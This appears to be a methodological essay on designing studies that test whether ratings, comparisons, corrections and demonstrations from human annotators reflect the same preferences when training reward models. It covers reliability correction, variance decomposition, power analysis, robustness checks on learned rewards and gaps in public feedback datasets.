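| Kind of feedback | Answers | Minutes | Minutes if everyone judged everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 48 | 16 | 160 |
| Comparisons | 48 | 24 | 240 |
| Corrections | 24 | 48 | 960 |
| Demonstrations | 8 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 128 | 128 | 1,560 |

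Judging everything would take each person 26 hours. Having each person judge only a small part of it, a method statisticians call planned missing data, reduces this to about two hours. The gaps don't bias the results as long as a computer assigns the requests and replies at random, because then which answers are missing doesn't depend on what people would have said. Each reply still gets 12 ratings and 12 comparisons per question, and 6 people correct it. Zhao and colleagues used a milder version of this method, in which specialists compared only half of the possible pairs of paintings. In a check on proxy data, rankings from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with rankings from all of them.

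Five people get each of the 24 possible orders of the four kinds of feedback. Everyone gives two kinds in a first session and the other two several days later, so a third of the people rate and compare on the same day and the rest on different days. If ratings and comparisons agree more in the same-day group, memory or shared misreadings account for part of the agreement. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) used a similar design for robot navigation, where each participant answered the same 25 questions in three interfaces, in random order.

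In a third session, people repeat a quarter of their tasks, with the two sides of each comparison swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used delayed repeats like these when people rated how similar two AI replies were. On average, their answers changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. The study also included pairs of identical replies to test whether people were paying attention, a check that would work here too.

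With the repeats, the whole study takes 320 hours and produces 19,200 answers, some of which will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments because of failed attention checks and similar problems, so recruiting about 140 people would be sensible.

### Reliability and corrected agreement

The researchers first subtract each person's average score for each kind of feedback and question, because a habit of scoring high doesn't show which replies are better. They then use the repeats to estimate reliability.

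Suppose a person's accuracy ratings correlate at 0.50 with her repeat ratings, and her accuracy comparisons correlate at 0.50 with her repeat comparisons. Her ratings correlate with her comparisons at 0.35. Random error limits that correlation to 0.50, so the corrected correlation is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Averaging over the 12 people who judge each reply raises the observed correlation to 0.66 and the reliability to 0.89, so the corrected correlation becomes 0.66 / 0.89 = 0.74. Random error therefore explains most of the original disagreement but not all of it.

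Reliability also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated an AI judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the replies varied. Researchers should therefore report this variation alongside the reliability, and they shouldn't reuse a reliability figure from another dataset.

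### Splitting the variance

A corrected correlation below 1 shows that the two kinds of feedback differ, but not whether everyone's answers shift in the same way. Researchers can test this with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. The table shows a split that would produce the correlations above.

| Source | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 20% | Some replies score higher, whoever judges them and however they do it |
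| Person | 12% | Some people score everything higher |
| Kind | 3% | One kind of feedback gives higher scores overall |
| Person × kind | 5% | A person is stricter in one kind than in another |
| Reply × person | 8% | A person likes particular replies in every kind |
| Reply × kind | 7% | One kind favours particular replies, whoever judges them |
| Reply × person × kind | 5% | A person favours particular replies in one kind only |
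| Random error | 40% | The rest, which doesn't recur |

The person, kind and person × kind effects move scores up or down without changing the order of the replies. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI judges, separates such effects from those that do change the order. The reply × kind effect matters most for a learned reward, because all annotators share it. Researchers should put the kinds on a common scale before estimating this effect. Otherwise, differences in how widely the kinds spread their scores would look like a reply × kind effect, even if every kind ranked the replies in the same order.

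Repeated measurements are essential for separating the most complex interaction from random error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, couldn't separate them because it had only one score for each combination of conditions. Small effects can produce negative variance estimates, which the study set to zero, as is customary. Standard mixed-model software can estimate the variances even when the data has planned gaps.

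Researchers should test a reply × kind effect against how much it varies between people. Otherwise, a few people's habits could be mistaken for a property of the kind of feedback. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators rated texts from eight AI systems. The differences between systems were large compared with random error (F = 18.6), but not compared with how much the annotators disagreed about the systems (F = 0.59, p = 0.76).

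Splitting the variance also helps with planning, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows for AI judges. When 12 people give one kind of feedback, the replies themselves account for 64% of the variance in average scores. With unlimited people, that share would be 74%. If the same 12 people give two kinds of feedback, the share is 77%, so adding a second kind would help more than adding any number of annotators.

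### How large an effect the study would catch

The researchers use the padded replies to test directly for a length bonus. For each request, they take how much padding raises the comparison score and subtract how much it raises the rating. If people really value length, that raises both scores equally and cancels out.

Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points after the researchers subtract each person's average, and their variance splits as in the table. For one request, random error and personal quirks add 0.42 to the variance of this difference. Other reply × kind effects could add as much as 0.79, for a total of 1.21. With 40 requests, the standard error of the average difference is then √(1.21 / 40) = 0.17 points, so the study would detect a true difference of about 0.5 points 80% of the time. If padding changes only length, the 0.79 disappears and the study could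 detect a difference of 0.3 points just as often.

Half a point is a large effect, about two-thirds of the standard deviation in quality among the replies. To detect smaller effects, the researchers should add requests instead of assigning more people to each reply. Doubling the people per reply lowers the smallest detectable difference only to 0.44, while doubling the requests lowers it to 0.34 for about the same amount of annotation.

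The study is more sensitive to disagreement in general. By the usual approximation, the corrected correlation of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.06. The design could probably distinguish a true correlation of 0.9 from perfect agreement, but less reliably for corrections, because fewer people correct each reply.

### Value factors and method factors

So far, the analysis has taken one question at a time. A factor model analyses accuracy and warmth together, so it can show whether ratings distort both in the same way. Maul gives the best-known version, which in simplified form is

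$$\text{score} = \text{constant} + \lambda \cdot \text{value} + \gamma \cdot \text{method} + \text{error},$$

with one factor for each value and one for each kind of feedback. Here λ and γ are the loadings.

This model often fails in practice. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector fitted the model to 18 published correlation matrices and had estimation problems with all but one. Their simulations showed that even a trivial mistake about one parameter can stop the software from finding a solution.

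Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, discuss a simpler model that the psychologist Eid and his colleagues developed. It has one method factor fewer than there are methods, because one method serves as the reference. If comparisons are the reference, the model for ratings is

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \lambda C + M + \text{error},$$

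where C is the comparison score without its random error, and M is the repeatable part of the rating that comparisons can't predict. Researchers can divide the people into two halves, so that each value has two scores for each kind. With ratings, comparisons and corrections, that gives 12 scores per reply. If M for accuracy correlates strongly with M for warmth, something about ratings affects both, such as a halo or a liking for neat formatting.

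However, M isn't a pure measure of the method effect in ratings, because C includes the method effect in comparisons. In the example, comparisons predict 55% of the repeatable variation that raters share, which leaves 45% for M. But the method effect in ratings accounts for only 26% of that variation (7 / 27). The rest of M comes from the method effect in comparisons, which makes them a worse predictor. Fitting the model again with ratings as the reference would not show which kind of feedback is closer to people's values.

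Eid's model suits kinds of feedback because each kind is distinct, whereas annotators are more like random draws from a pool. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* warns that researchers often use a model meant for one of these situations in the other. When different annotators judge different replies, as they do here, factor models that include the annotators can be fitted with the software package described in *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*.

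### Weights and thresholds

The factor model leaves out demonstrations because they don't score existing replies, but the researchers include them when testing measurement invariance. People outside the study first measure the accuracy, warmth and length of every reply, including those that participants wrote or corrected. The researchers then use the answers about overall quality, the final corrected texts and the written messages to estimate how much weight each of these features has in each kind of feedback.

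Economists' pooled-likelihood test can then check whether the weights are proportional across kinds of feedback. With four kinds of feedback and three features, the test has 3 × 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, so the usual 5% cutoff is 12.59. This cutoff is only approximate because each person gives many answers. It is safer to simulate data with proportional weights and realistic differences between people, and see how large the test statistic gets by chance.

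If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the researchers can repeat it without demonstrations. They can then check whether using the assembled messages brings the weight on length closer to the weight found in the other kinds of feedback. If it does, that would suggest the difference came from effort rather than values.

Thresholds are easiest to test when the scale stays the same, as with first-day ratings and their repeats. If only the intercepts differ, people have become stricter or more lenient but still care about the same things. Geiser and colleagues also test for equal error variances, which here would show whether the repeats are noisier than the first-day ratings.

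### Checks on the learned rewards

The next checks apply to reward models that the researchers train separately on each kind of feedback. One is to see how well each model predicts a kind it wasn't trained on, using new requests and new people. The results might look like this:

| | Correct on comparisons | Correct on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 70% | 64% |
| Trained on ratings | 65% | 67% |

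Comparing the two models within a column is more informative than comparing one model's scores across a row, because ratings may be harder to predict. If one model did better in both columns, it may just have had better data. Here, each model outperforms the other on the kind of feedback it was trained on, which suggests that each has learned something specific to that kind. For demonstrations, one possible test is how highly a reward model scores a person's own message compared with other people's.

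*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a test that looks similar, in which a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels had to rank pairs of replies. But those labels came from an existing set of comparisons, so any method effect in the comparisons would have affected the labels too.

Another check is to change one surface feature of a reply and see which reward changes. *DynaCF* (2026) calculates the gap in reward between a preferred reply and a rejected one, then rewrites the preferred reply to remove features such as padding or formatting without changing its content. It records how much the gap changes and whether the preference flips.

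Suppose removing the padding lowers the gap from 0.8 to −0.1 for the comparison-trained model, but only from 0.7 to 0.6 for the rating-trained one. If the two rewards have similar scales, training on comparisons has made the model reward padding much more than training on ratings has. DynaCF's score would need one change for this purpose, because it assigns a sensitivity of zero to any reply without a valid rewrite, which would make untested replies look perfectly robust.

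Asking annotators for their reasons is not enough to detect method variance, because people can favour a neatly formatted reply without noticing that the formatting influenced them. Wang and colleagues found that annotators mentioned style in only 5.9% of their explanations, and took this as a sign that the instructions had kept them focused on substance. The instructions may have had that effect, but the figure can't rule out influence that annotators didn't notice.

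A very low rationality parameter, β, is another warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot estimate β from people's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If β is low for every reward the robot considers, then none of them explains what the person did. For a push, their estimate is

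$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)},$$

where u is the force she used and u* is the smallest force that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. The constant λ is how much she dislikes effort, and k is the number of directions in which she can push.

Suppose the robot's model of a person's preferences includes only the cup's height, k is 2 and λ is 1. She first pushes the cup almost straight down, so the squared forces are 1.1 and 1.0 and the estimate is 10. Then she pushes mostly sideways to keep the cup away from a laptop. The squared forces are now 5 and 1, so the estimate is 0.25. The robot should infer that she cares about something its model leaves out, and barely change its weights.

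For replies, the repeats help to distinguish a poor model from careless people. If people make the same choice 82% of the time, each choice matches a settled preference about 90% of the time. A reward that captured those preferences should therefore predict about 90% of choices. If the best reward predicts only 60%, making β low, carelessness can't be the main reason. The reward may lack a feature that people respond to, or people may want different things.

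A normal β doesn't rule out a method effect. If comparisons favour long replies and the reward model can represent length, the model will fit the bias well and β will be high. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a flexible model can explain almost any single piece of feedback, so the mismatch may appear only after a lot of varied data.

### Reward models that share a base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. If reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons share a base model, they may agree because of what they inherited from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on two families of base model, Llama and Gemma, and found lasting differences in the values the reward models favoured, even when the source and quantity of feedback were the same.

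Combining reward models doesn't necessarily remove such errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were more robust than single ones, especially when their members had different pretraining, but failed when all members made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that adding correlated judges provides less information than the number of extra votes suggests.

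Researchers should train reward models on each kind of feedback with at least two base models. Suppose the scores from a rating-trained and a comparison-trained reward model correlate at 0.80 when the two share a base model and at 0.55 when they don't. The 0.55 is the better measure of agreement between the two kinds of feedback, though it may still be too high because different base models are trained on much of the same text.

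### From pattern to remedy

The table matches the patterns these analyses might reveal to likely causes and remedies.

| Pattern | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor agreement on repeats, but corrected agreement between kinds close to 1 | Unreliability | Use more annotators per reply and clearer instructions, and keep pooling |
| Proportional weights, but a lower β in one kind | Different noise | Pool the data with a separate β for each kind |
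| The same order of replies, but different levels or cutoffs | Different thresholds | Estimate thresholds for each kind and person, and don't reuse a cutoff across kinds |
| Weights that aren't proportional and stay that way on repeats | Different feature weights | Find the feature responsible and give it a separate weight in each kind, or decide which kind to follow |
| Answers that change with the day and the wording, even when people take their time | No stable preference | Leave these answers out or give them less weight, and ask a narrower question |
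| Consistent repeats, but a low β in every kind | A missing feature or a wrong model of people | Study the answers the model predicts worst |

The many-facet Rasch model is one way to estimate thresholds. It puts an annotator's strictness and an item's level on one scale. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) applied it to vets' and veterinary students' judgments of how harmful a claim would be if it were wrong. The experts agreed only moderately, and the model separates the harmfulness of a claim from each expert's sensitivity to harm. A developer could add thresholds for each kind of feedback in the same way.

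Unreliability and the lack of a stable preference both cause poor agreement on repeated tasks, so they can be hard to tell apart. Giving people more time should improve agreement if the cause is unreliability, but not if they lack a stable preference. The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose can also help, but they require equivalent questions in different wordings, so the researchers should reword some of the repeated tasks.

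### What public datasets lack

Several public datasets contain more than one kind of feedback. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has ratings and comparisons from the same annotators, but they gave both in one sitting. Its successor seems more promising because it adds corrections. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes written criticism and edits from more than 7,000 annotators, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds comparisons of replies from the same source. However, the editors came from separate pools and worked from other people's criticism, so their edits don't necessarily reflect their own preferences. The comparisons also leave out replies on which annotators disagreed strongly, which are the most likely to reveal a method effect.

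*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) comes closest to including demonstrations. Volunteers wrote most of its 69,614 assistant messages, and others scored messages on qualities such as helpfulness and humour and ranked replies to the same prompt. It has no corrections. Each published rank combines several people's rankings, so researchers can't use it to check whether one person's ranking matches her own ratings. A few very active users also contributed a large share of the data.

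The Chinese painting data from Zhao and colleagues have the best design, but they include no demonstrations or corrections, and only the comparisons have repeats. The data from Jiang and colleagues have 25 ratings or choices per item for chatbot replies, but no other kinds of feedback. For agents that act in an environment, Metz and colleagues note that an earlier project defined five kinds of feedback but collected human annotations for only two.

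Research on the preferences of AI systems themselves has a similar gap. According to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), five published studies used four families of instrument, and nobody had compared any two families on the same outcomes and models.

### A version for ordinary data collection

Few data teams will pay for 320 hours of extra annotation, but a much smaller check can fit into a normal project. Suppose a team is collecting 20,000 comparisons at 30 seconds each, or about 167 hours in total, and selects 300 of the pairs at random. About a week after an annotator first compares one of these pairs, she compares it again with the sides swapped. On each of two other days, she rates both replies separately, using a 100-point slider so that ties are rare. This adds about nine hours, or less than 6%.

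The team can then calculate three agreement rates: comparisons with repeated comparisons (A_C), ratings with repeated ratings (A_R), and ratings with comparisons. If both kinds reflect the same preference and their errors are unrelated, the third should be about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sqrt{(2A_C - 1)(2A_R - 1)}\Big).$$

Suppose repeated comparisons of the same pair give the same verdict 74% of the time, and verdicts derived from repeated ratings match 68% of the time. Ratings and comparisons should then agree on about 71% of pairs. If they agree on only 60%, the shortfall is 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4. This check would usually detect a shortfall of about 10 points, but it would not detect any bias that ratings and comparisons share.

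Rewriting replies to test the reward model takes hardly any annotator time, so the team can run that check as well. If the team already collects edits, it can ask the same users or annotators to compare a few of the drafts they edited. If it finds a clear shortfall, it could then run the larger study on only the types of request where ratings and comparisons disagree most.
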